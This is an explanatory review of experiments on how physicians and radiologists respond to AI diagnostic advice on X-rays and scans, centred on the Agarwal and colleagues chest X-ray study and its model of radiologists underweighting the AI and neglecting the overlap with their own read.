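Physicians made significantly better diagnoses with boxes when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their diagnoses were slightly worse with boxes, but that difference could easily be chance. Their accuracy with wrong advice was lower than in Gaube's experiment, probably because they had to give the right diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one.

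False alarms and false reassurance from the AI both misled the physicians. When the AI correctly called a healthy patient's film normal, 92% agreed. When it suggested pneumonia for the same film, only 17 of 56 called it normal. Another film showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI gave the correct diagnosis, 88% of the physicians got it right, but only 10 of 48 did when the AI called the film normal.

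Physicians who saw boxes also decided sooner, after about 19 seconds with the advice compared with 23 for those who saw example images. They were quicker to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take noticeably longer when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, so most of them probably didn't realize anything was wrong.

Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment didn't compare a box with a diagnosis alone. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison, but only with correct advice. Marking the relevant area raised the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

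### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI's score, and others also saw a heatmap. The average of their sensitivity and specificity was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. This is encouraging, but the AI was wrong on only about five of the 50 X-rays, so the averages are weak evidence of how heatmaps affect radiologists when the AI is wrong.

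Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI that was wrong much more often, on nine of 21 examinations. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, rather than radiologists. They had to decide whether X-rays of arms and hands, not chests, showed anything wrong. They answered first without AI, then with a heatmap, and finally with a label giving the AI's verdict and its confidence.

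| | No AI | With heatmap | With label as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Overall, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Only the rise was statistically significant. The entire rise came after the label appeared, whereas most of the fall came with the heatmap. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

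The fall looks small beside the results for chest X-rays and mammograms, but the comparison isn't fair. Participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their last answer for the whole examination of two or more images. Seeing all of the images would probably help them even without AI. If so, the 13.4-point gain overstates the benefit of correct feedback, and the 4.8-point fall understates the harm of incorrect feedback. Participants also initially got only about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and many viewed the images on a phone.

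In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) also had poor results with heatmaps, which led to more wrong diagnoses than any other format they tested. However, they surveyed only 33 physicians and medical students and showed them one wrong AI diagnosis per format, so the heatmap may have been paired with a harder case.

### Written explanations

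An AI system can also explain its diagnosis in sentences, much as a radiologist would in a report. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested such explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 films, 20 with only the AI's suggested finding, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

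When the AI was wrong, readers with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than readers with only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than readers with both. Readers still liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the AI with text, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, so Kayser and colleagues could look at wrong diagnoses that came with largely accurate descriptions. Readers were 10.1% more likely to agree with these diagnoses when they saw the explanation than when they saw none. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly. A reader who checks such a description against the X-ray will find much of it accurate, and may take this as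 support for the diagnosis.

Specialists may be better at spotting a bad argument. No chest X-ray experiment covered here has tested long written explanations on radiologists alone, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested them on radiologists using CT and MRI scans. In that study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with advice from GPT-4, a language model that was already old by then. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time, roughly as often as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

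A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. The difference between formats was much larger here than in any of the chest X-ray experiments, but the model didn't make the same mistakes in each format. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list and in four when it reasoned step by step. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more believable, or those cases may have been harder.

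## Why did a better-than-average AI not improve chest X-ray reading?

In most of the experiments above, researchers either invented the AI's mistakes or chose cases where it failed. Those experiments don't show whether radiologists do better with a good AI that makes only its usual mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 Stanford patients. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and the radiologists changed their answers when they could see its predictions. Yet on average they were no more accurate with the AI than without it.

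### What the radiologists saw

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes described the symptoms in detail, while others contained little more than the word "trauma". Varying the AI and the history separately let the researchers measure what each added.

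The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 Stanford research system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example films with its predictions and had to pass a short quiz. About 60% of them had used AI tools for radiology before. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

The slider had six labelled zones, the lowest for probabilities below 10% and the highest for 90% or more. A slider records changes of mind that a yes-or-no question would miss. For example, a radiologist who moves from 10% to 40% after seeing the AI might answer "no" both times.

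The main analysis covers two broad findings that the researchers chose in advance: airspace opacity (a pale patch in the lungs) and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest. For each answer, they calculated the deviation, the distance between the radiologist's probability and the expert panel's verdict (1 for present, 0 for absent). A lower deviation is better. A radiologist who gives 30% when the panel judged the finding absent has a deviation of 0.30.

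### Three designs

Radiologists differ widely in skill, and their time is expensive. If one group had read with AI and another without it, differences between the groups could have hidden all but a very large effect. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had every radiologist read both with and without AI, in one of three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | How often each patient appeared |
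|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 159 | 60 | Once, in one of the four conditions |
| **2** | 33 | 60 | Four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| **3** | 35 | 50 | Twice, first without AI and then with it |

In the first design, each radiologist read a given patient's X-ray only once, so they couldn't remember it from an earlier reading. But this design can't show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular X-ray changes when they see the AI's prediction.

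The second design can, but it took several months, so the researchers recruited staff radiologists from VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, who could commit to all four sessions. These radiologists might have remembered the AI's predictions from an earlier session. The researchers checked for this and found that answers moved towards the AI's prediction only when it was on the screen.

In the third design, the radiologists gave all their unaided answers before they saw any of the AI's predictions, so memory of the predictions couldn't have affected those answers. But they always had the AI on their second look at a film, and a second look might help by itself. The AI's average effect on accuracy didn't differ significantly between the designs.

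The data are public under the name Collab-CXR, and other researchers have used them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines which of 140 radiologists gained from the AI. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the first design to test a method for deciding when to consult a radiologist at all.

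### Closer to the AI but no closer to the panel

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine each radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, which would beat 86% of the radiologists. So the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked, and using both could improve accuracy.

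| | X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the AI's probability** | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| **Deviation from the panel's verdict** | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| **Time per patient** | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

With the AI on the screen, the radiologists' probabilities were 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they were paying attention to it. But they were no closer to the panel's verdict, and the margin of error rules out an average improvement of more than about 2%. The AI didn't save time either.

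Clinical history reduced the deviation by 4.0%. The gain is modest, but it shows that the experiment could detect an improvement of this size and that the radiologists could use extra information.

### Help on some films, harm on others

The AI's average effect on accuracy was zero because it helped on some films and did harm on others. When it put the probability of a condition below 20%, radiologists who could see its estimate were closer to the panel's verdict than those who couldn't. When its estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who could see it were further from the verdict and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. There were too few films with higher probabilities to say much about them.

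The effects can cancel out, as in this hypothetical example of two healthy patients. A radiologist thinks the first has a 25% chance of an opacity, sees the AI's estimate of 5%, and lowers the estimate to 18%. The same radiologist thinks the second has a 5% chance, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and goes up to 12%. The radiologist moves towards the AI's estimate both times, but the deviation falls by 0.07 for the first patient and rises by 0.07 for the second.

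Follow-up recommendations in the Collab-CXR data show a similar split. Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* compared readings with the AI to readings with clinical history alone. The AI lowered the odds of a follow-up recommendation by 8% when its confidence was below the median and raised them by 66% when its confidence was above it.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that radiologists did better with the AI on films they had been unsure about without it, and worse on films where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

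This second pattern is weaker evidence, because some of it would probably appear without any AI. Radiologists who read the same film twice rarely give the same probability. If the first answer was close to zero, the second can hardly be lower and will often be higher, which looks like harm from the AI if the patient is healthy. Answers near 50% will tend to move back towards the radiologist's usual, lower figure, which looks like help from the AI. Sorting films by the AI's probability avoids this problem, because that number doesn't depend on the radiologist's first answer.

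### Why extra information should not hurt

Economists compare real people with an ideal "Bayesian" reader, who follows the rules of probability and knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate both to disease and to their own judgement. Seeing the AI's prediction can't make this reader worse on average, because they would keep their unaided answer whenever a prediction, say 40%, carried no useful information. Bad luck could make them do worse on a single film, but not over a large group of films with similar predictions. The radiologists did worse with the AI over a whole range of predictions, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they weren't reasoning like the ideal reader.

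The argument has a gap, because a reader who gives the correct probability can score worse on the deviation measure than one who doesn't. Suppose the AI shows 40% on 100 films and the condition is present in 40 of them. A reader who answers 40% every time is right about the odds and has an average deviation of 0.48. A reader who answers 10% every time underestimates the risk but has a lower average deviation, 0.42. An ideal reader could therefore appear to get worse after learning that the AI was uncertain.

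Counting wrong follow-up decisions doesn't fully solve this, because it weights misses and false alarms equally. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss. Someone with those priorities should accept extra false alarms to avoid a few misses.

The researchers also estimated what an ideal reader would have answered on the same films. With the AI, that reader would have come much closer to the panel's verdicts, even on the deviation measure. Where the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own probability after seeing it, while the ideal reader would on average have lowered theirs. This difference is hard to attribute to the choice of measure.

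One reason may be that the AI's probabilities were too high. They averaged about 31% in the first design, while the panel found an opacity in about 16% of patients and a heart or mid-chest abnormality in about 13%. If so, a displayed 30% often meant a considerably lower risk, and a radiologist who took it at face value would raise their estimate when they should have lowered it. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy and AUC, but neither would have shown that the probabilities were too high.

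In that case, the radiologists may have reasoned sensibly but misunderstood what the numbers meant. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility open, though in the model they fitted, radiologists give the AI's read too little weight and treat it as independent of their own.

### The expert panel as judge

The most serious objection is that the panel's five specialists could be wrong, and that they had read the clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with other reference standards, including the average answer of the other radiologists in the experiment.

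| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Change in deviation with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel, present if average above 50%** | 78% | +0.003 |
| **Panel, present if average above 30%** | 78% | −0.001 |
| **Panel, clear cases only** | 61% | +0.007 |
| **Other participants, with clinical history** | 43% | +0.008 |
| **Other participants, X-ray alone** | 48% | +0.019 |

The AI did not clearly help under any of these standards. It came closest when the researchers scored answers against the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The AI then reduced the answers' deviation from that average by about 3%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

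But the claim that the AI was better than most radiologists depends on the panel. When judged against the other participants' answers, the AI ranked slightly below the middle of the group. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because it rewards radiologists for agreeing with their peers, including on shared mistakes. Even so, the formula that combined the AI's answer with a radiologist's own beat 63% to 65% of the radiologists by these standards. The radiologists were therefore missing a possible gain even if the AI was only average.

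The measured benefit of clinical history also depends on the reference standard. It disappears when the standard comes from participants who saw only the X-ray, but using the history can hardly improve a reader's score against a standard set without it.

CT scans show many abnormalities that X-rays can't. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compared 1,707 chest X-rays with CT scans of the same patients taken within two weeks. Radiologists could see only 55.4% of the CT-confirmed abnormalities on the X-rays. Scoring readers against CT alone, rather than against a panel, would therefore count them as wrong for missing things that weren't visible. A panel is a reasonable way to judge how well someone reads an X-ray, but it can't show whether patients would have been better off.

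### Order, pay and the slider

The effect of practice can easily be mistaken for a benefit of AI. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024) describes a competition in which 111 radiologists scored an average of 597 on 50 films without AI and 619 on another 50 with it, and their time fell by about 40%. The films with AI always came second, so the radiologists may have sped up because they had got used to the task. The second set of films may also have been easier.

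Agarwal and colleagues randomized the order of the conditions in the first two designs, and their participants got faster with practice but no more accurate. The researchers also found no benefit from the AI when they used only the first condition each radiologist encountered. Randomizing the order is a better safeguard against order effects than this check, which uses so few readings that it could miss a fairly large effect.

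Radiologists might also not try very hard when no patient depends on the answer, so the researchers offered some of them a $120 gift card if their answers came close enough to the panel's. On films without clinical history, the AI moved these radiologists' answers 0.054 towards its own, compared with 0.033 for the others. The bonus didn't make them significantly more accurate. Effort also seems to have been close to normal, since participants with clinical history disagreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the films for patient care (19% of the time).

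Radiologists don't normally report percentages, and two who are equally suspicious of a condition may give different numbers. The researchers corrected for this by replacing each answer with the rate at which the panel found the condition when radiologists gave that answer. They also tried using only the six labelled zones. The pattern of help and harm remained in both cases.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, instead converted the slider answers to yes or no at a 50% cutoff, for all 15 findings with an AI prediction. Accuracy was slightly higher with AI (90.61%) than without it (90.09%), but this measure is a poor guide to diagnostic skill because most of the findings are rare. By the panel's standard, answering "no" to every question would have scored about 94%. The gain may come mainly from radiologists raising fewer false alarms with AI, which would fit the benefit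 they got from its low probabilities.

### Would a newer AI have helped?

Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, but the AI in it is seven years old. It reduced every X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels, far less detail than a radiologist sees.

Newer systems don't always outperform radiologists, however. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) describes a study in which an AI had a sensitivity of 64.4% on chest X-rays, compared with 49.2% for emergency physicians and 83.9% for an expert radiologist. In another study, an algorithm detected 95.0% of critical findings and radiologists detected 84.4%. The result depends on the product, the findings and the readers it is compared with, so an AI that outperforms emergency physicians may be of little help to a chest specialist.

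Some systems also flag more findings than a specialist would. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026), software marked 730 findings on a set of X-rays, while a senior radiologist reported 600. The software marked 173 nodules and the senior radiologist reported 92, so at least 81 of the software's nodules were false alarms by that standard. Two young radiologists reported 406 and 452 findings when working alone, and 449 and 502 with the software. They evidently didn't accept everything it marked, but the totals don't show how many of the marks they passed over were correct.

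A better AI would presumably be uncertain less often, so fewer films would fall in the range where Agarwal and colleagues found harm. The average effect could then become positive even if radiologists used the AI no more skilfully. Better-calibrated probabilities might also help if inflated ones were part of the problem.

Some newer systems also do a different job. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) describes one that receives the X-ray with a basic patient history and writes a draft report, which the radiologist pastes into the hospital's system and edits. CheXpert did not have the patient history, which was one advantage the radiologists had over it. A radiologist who starts from a draft may never form an opinion of their own before seeing the AI's, as participants in the third design had to.

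## What does it mean to underweight the AI and misjudge its overlap with one's own read?

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment moved towards the AI's estimates without getting closer to the expert panel's verdicts. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists combine the AI's read with their own. In the best-fitting version, radiologists give the AI's read too little weight and treat it as independent of their own, even though both come from the same film.

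### The formula

Someone with two independent pieces of evidence should add them on the log-odds scale. People may not do this correctly, so the formula puts a weight on each piece. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the formula from work the economist David Grether published in 1980 and 1992.

*Log-odds reported with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI read) + d × log-odds of one's own read*

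The radiologist's own read already accounts for how common the condition is, so the base rate doesn't need a separate term. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1. A radiologist who ignores the AI has a b of 0. The weights act as exponents on the ordinary odds scale, so a b of 0.5 reduces a likelihood ratio of 9 to 3.

Automation bias, in the economists' sense, means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that b is smaller. If b and d are equal but below 1, the radiologist treats both sources alike and gives answers closer to 50% than the evidence justifies.

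Radiologists can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. For an AI read of, say, 36%, the stand-alone ratio is how many times as often the AI gives that figure to patients with the condition as to patients without it. But a radiologist who has already looked at the film needs the adjusted ratio, which is the same comparison limited to films that look to them like this one. Signal dependence neglect means using the stand-alone ratio, which doesn't take the radiologist's own read into account.

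One of the two ratios can be above 1 while the other is below 1. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition. The AI shows a probability of about 36% for 10 of the 100 sick patients and 18 of the 900 healthy ones. Those are 10% of the sick patients and 2% of the healthy ones, so the stand-alone ratio is 5.

Of 100 patients to whom the radiologist gives a 25% chance of being sick, 25 are sick. The AI shows 36% for four of the 25 sick patients (16%) and 15 of the 75 healthy ones (20%). The adjusted ratio is therefore 16/20, or 0.8, so an AI read of 36% should make the radiologist slightly less worried.

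This happens because 36% is high for a typical film but low for a film with a suspicious patch. A patch that worries the radiologist usually raises the AI's estimate too. If the patch were a sign of disease, the AI would often show 60% or 70%, so 36% is mildly reassuring.

### Two worked cases

Suppose again that 10% of patients have the condition, and that the radiologist considers a needless follow-up half as bad as a miss, as the typical participant did. This radiologist should order a follow-up once the odds that the patient has the condition pass 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The two patients below are invented, but the weights, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, are Agarwal and colleagues' estimates.

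| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist's own read** | 25% | 5% |
| **AI read** | 36% | 69% |
| **Stand-alone ratio** | 5 | 20 |
| **Adjusted ratio** | 0.8 | 20 |
| **Correct belief** | 21% | 51% |
| **Radiologist's belief under the model** | 37% | 14% |
| **Correct decision** | No follow-up | Follow-up |
| **Radiologist's decision** | Follow-up | No follow-up |

Patient A has the suspicious patch. The radiologist starts at odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, and multiplying those odds by the adjusted ratio of 0.8 would lower the probability to 21%. Instead, the radiologist uses the stand-alone ratio of 5. The b of 0.26 shrinks that ratio to about 1.5, which still raises the odds when they should have fallen. The d of 0.88 also moves the radiologist's own read slightly towards 50%, from 25% to about 28%. Together these raise the radiologist's belief to 37%, and the radiologist orders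 a needless follow-up.

Patient B's film looks almost normal to the radiologist, but the AI has flagged an area that they passed over. Their own read doesn't help predict what the AI would show here, so the ratio is 20 whether or not they account for that read, and the correct belief is 51%. The radiologist treats the 20 as about 2.2, reaches only 14% and sends the patient home, although about half of patients like B have the condition.

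Without the AI, the radiologist would not have ordered a follow-up for either patient, so the AI read caused the error with patient A and failed to prevent the one with patient B. The radiologist followed the same rule both times, even though patient A's case looks like automation bias in the medical sense and patient B's looks like algorithm aversion.

Correcting only the weight would solve the problem for patient B but worsen the one for patient A. If the radiologist gave the AI's read as much weight as their own, with b and d both at 0.88, their belief would rise to 51% for patient B and 61% for patient A. Underweighting the AI therefore limits the damage when the radiologist has misjudged what the AI's read means.

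The AI isn't wrong about patient A either, because someone who knew only its output should put the probability at 36%. An AI read can therefore mislead a radiologist even when it is accurate given the information it is based on. This is a different problem from the one in the mammography experiments, where the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Agarwal and colleagues prove that an AI read can't make decisions worse on average if a radiologist uses the adjusted ratio, has a d of exactly 1 and errs only by giving the AI too little weight. This radiologist's belief moves from their own read in the right direction, but not far enough. If it crosses the 33% threshold, the correct belief must cross it too. So whenever the AI changes a decision, the new decision is better, given the information in the two reads. Some decisions that should change do not,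 as with patient B, but the radiologist would have made those errors without the AI.

There is no such guarantee when a radiologist overweights the AI, because their belief can move past the correct one. Suppose a radiologist's own read is 25% and the adjusted ratio is 1.3. The correct belief is 30%, which is below the threshold. With a b of 2, the radiologist would reach 36% and order a follow-up.

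The proof also fails if d isn't exactly 1. With a d of 0.88, a radiologist whose own read was 32% would move to 34%, crossing the threshold, after seeing an AI read that carried no information. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the theory to be a useful guide. That seems reasonable, since a two-point shift matters only for patients already close to the threshold.

Signal dependence neglect can do harm whatever the weights are. If the stand-alone ratio points the wrong way, a lower b shrinks the update but doesn't reverse it. The researchers needed this second mistake in their model because underweighting alone can't explain why radiologists did worse when the AI was uncertain.

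### Estimating what the radiologist saw

In laboratory studies of how people update their beliefs, researchers usually choose the evidence and know exactly how strong it is. With a real X-ray, they can't know what a radiologist noticed, so Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologist's unaided answer as a stand-in. This limited the analysis to 11,420 assessments by the 68 radiologists who had read the same films both with and without the AI.

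The researchers next estimated what an ideal reader would have believed. They used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision rules, to learn how often the expert panel found a condition for each combination of unaided answer and AI estimate. They made predictions only for patients left out of the training data. The adjusted ratio is the ideal reader's odds divided by the odds of the radiologist's unaided read. For patient A, the odds are 1 to 3 before the AI read and 4 to 15 after it, so the ratio is 0.8. The stand-alone ratio starts from the base rate instead of the radiologist's read.

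Radiologists rarely give the same film the same probability twice, and this random variation would make d look smaller than it is. The researchers corrected for this using other radiologists' answers for the same film, which reflect what is visible on it but not the individual radiologist's random error.

They then looked for the values of b and d that made the errors as unrelated as possible to the AI's estimate and the other radiologists' answers. The J-statistic measures how much of a relationship remains, so a lower value means a better fit. They compared three versions of the model.

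| How radiologists judge the strength of the AI read | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As if their own read did not exist** | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| **Allowing for their own read of the same condition** | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| **Allowing for both reads of all conditions** | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version with signal dependence neglect fits far better than the other two (p < 0.001 against each in direct tests between the models). Those tests found no significant difference between the other two. In the best-fitting version, radiologists also consider each condition separately, so the AI's estimate for one finding doesn't affect how they interpret its estimate for another.

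In all three versions, radiologists give the AI's evidence much less weight (b) than their own (d), so the evidence for automation neglect doesn't depend on which version is right. In the preferred version, they give it about 30% as much weight.

The result holds under several changes of method. In a November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used a different machine-learning method, a random forest, and estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. Including all the findings for which the AI gave an estimate leaves b at 0.26 and raises d to 1.07. For the overall judgement of whether a film is abnormal, b is 0.24 and d is 0.89. The model with signal dependence neglect fits best each time.

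In one check, Agarwal and colleagues refitted the model with unaided reads calibrated to match how often the panel found the condition. This raised b to 0.60 and lowered d to 0.64, and automation neglect almost disappeared.

The version with signal dependence neglect still fits better than the other two, although all three J-statistics are much higher (93, 551 and 420). Some of the change in d may arise because the researchers calibrated the unaided read but not the answer given with the AI, which puts the two sides of the formula on different scales. Even so, the claim that radiologists give the AI less than a third of the weight they give their own read depends on taking their unaided percentages at face value.

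The weights also describe radiologists as a group, and individuals vary around them. About 48% of the participants did better on average with the AI than without it.

### When the two ratios disagree

The researchers could also check one of the model's predictions directly against the films. If radiologists rely on the stand-alone ratio, the AI should make their assessments worse wherever that ratio and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions. The two ratios did so in 22.5% of assessments.

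The table shows how the AI changed radiologists' deviation from the panel's verdict, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Stand-alone and adjusted ratios | Share of assessments | Observed change | Predicted with both mistakes | Predicted with underweighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same direction, stand-alone no stronger** | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| **Same direction, stand-alone stronger** | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
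| **Opposite directions** | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

Radiologists did get worse where the ratios pointed in opposite directions. On the same assessments, an ideal reader would have improved by 0.085, and a reader whose only error was underweighting the AI would have improved by 0.060. The three observed changes in the table, weighted by their shares, come to about +0.002, which accounts for the AI's lack of any average benefit.

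The model predicts the direction of each change much better than its size. It accounts for about half of the harm where the ratios disagree. Where they agree and the stand-alone ratio is the stronger one, the model predicts almost no harm, because a b of 0.26 makes it hard to overshoot. Yet this group is so large that it contributed more to the total harm than the cases of disagreement did. In the top row, the observed improvement is closer to the prediction of the model with underweighting only.

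Chance variation in the unaided answers may explain some of the gap, because the researchers sorted the assessments partly by those answers.

Sorting by the AI's estimate avoids most of this problem. Radiologists raised their probabilities when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, whereas a reader who only underweighted the AI would have lowered them. Of the versions the researchers compared, only the one with signal dependence neglect reproduces this rise.

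### What the model takes for granted

The adjusted ratio is correct only if a radiologist's slider answers capture everything their read of the film shares with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues state this as an assumption of conditional independence, meaning that, given the panel's verdict and the radiologist's unaided probabilities, nothing else the radiologist saw should help predict the AI's estimate.

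A few percentages may not capture what a radiologist saw in the image. One radiologist may answer 25% because of a faint patch at the top of a lung, and another because the film is blurred. An AI read of 36% should mean different things to them, but if their other answers were also the same, the method would give both the same adjusted ratio. The researchers' fullest version helps by using the radiologist's answers for all conditions, but two people can still give the same set of answers for different reasons. If such cases are common, the "ideal reader" in the comparison does not quite make the best possible use of the AI read.

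The adjusted ratio is also harder to estimate than the stand-alone one, which could put the losing versions at a disadvantage. When the researchers refitted the models with another statistical method, b fell from 0.53 to −0.01 in the fullest version but stayed at 0.26 in the winning one. A change that large could mean that the fullest version describes radiologists badly, or that its ratio is too imprecise for a stable estimate.

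The formula also assumes that radiologists combine the two reads linearly on the log-odds scale. When the researchers added squared terms to allow a curve, the boundary between ordering a follow-up and not ordering one hardly moved. They also limited all probabilities to between 5% and 95% before taking logarithms, so the model can't distinguish a radiologist who thinks a condition is almost impossible from one who puts it at 5%.

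The researchers' model fits the data better than a simpler explanation, which is that radiologists report whichever number is higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps because they fear being sued for a miss. That rule would explain why the participants raised their estimates when the AI was uncertain. But it would never lead them to lower an estimate, and they did lower theirs, on average, when the AI's was close to zero.

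Radiologists may instead move part of the way towards the AI's figure, without thinking about likelihood ratios. For patient A, a radiologist who went a fifth of the way would rise from 25% to 27%, which is also the wrong direction. The two explanations differ when the AI's figure falls between the base rate and the radiologist's own read. If the base rate is 10% and the radiologist's own read is 25%, an AI read of 15% would lower the estimate of someone who moves towards the AI's figure, but raise the estimate of someone who treats the AI as independent, because 15% is still above the base rate. Comparing such films could help to separate the explanations.

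A radiologist who allows for the overlap but accepts the AI's inflated percentages as accurate would also raise an estimate that should have been lowered. None of the three versions describes this case.

The researchers preregistered the experiment and its main outcomes, but not the model or the tests comparing its versions, so they could have seen the results before choosing which versions to compare. The checks with other findings and methods make it less likely that the result is a fluke of one calculation, but they all reuse the same 68 radiologists. Fitting the model to a new group of radiologists, with a different AI, would be a much stronger test.

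### The same mistakes in the laboratory

Both mistakes also appear in experiments that have nothing to do with medicine or AI, where researchers know exactly what the right answer is.

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for overlapping evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count information that reaches them by more than one route. In the task, as described in a 2013 version of the paper, participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container, using unbiased but imprecise estimates from four computers. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer.

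In one round, the four computers gave 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew how the reports worked, they could recover the original numbers. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate, that estimate must be 9. Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because they would count computer A's estimate of 12 several times. Enke and Zimmermann report that the median answer was 9.2 in this group and 7.95 in the group that saw the original estimates.

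Enke and Zimmermann scored such answers from 0, for correctly allowing for the overlap, to 1, for not allowing for it. In the online appendix to the published article, they report a median score of 0.68 for people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for those who saw independent ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed this, and participants didn't improve over ten rounds, although they received no feedback. About 17% of them were close to fully rational, while the rest mostly ignored the overlap. In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero.

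Radiologists have a harder problem than these participants, who knew exactly how the reports overlapped and needed only arithmetic to correct for it. Nobody tells radiologists how often the AI will share their impression of a film. The laboratory result makes it more believable that radiologists would ignore the overlap, but it doesn't show that they could correct for it. Participants who double-counted computer A's estimate gave it too much influence, whereas a radiologist who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction, as with patient A.

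*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel to underweighting. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red after seeing random draws, some their own and some a partner's from the same urn. A partner's draw is exactly as informative as one's own, so weighting them differently is a mistake.

In the first experiment, with 500 people in Chennai, India, participants adjusted their guesses 54% less in response to a partner's draws than to their own when the two had to discuss what they had seen. The gap was 87% when the experimenter told participants what their partner had drawn, so poor communication wasn't the reason. In a second experiment, participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws, and the gap was still 41%. It was 17% among 4,489 people in Britain and the United States who did the task online.

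By the same measure, the main estimates for radiologists imply that they give the AI about 70% less weight than their own read. With calibrated reads, the gap is only about 6%. These comparisons are loose because two draws from an urn are equivalent evidence, while an AI's read and a radiologist's are not. But the partners in the urn experiments were people, so radiologists could underweight an AI without being biased against machines. Conlon and colleagues mention doctors who use AI tools as one group their findings might apply to.

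People also seem to be unaware that they do this. In the online experiment, 77% of participants said they had treated their own and their partner's draws alike, yet these same people responded 15% less to their partner's. A radiologist who sincerely reports weighing the AI's read fairly could be making the same mistake.

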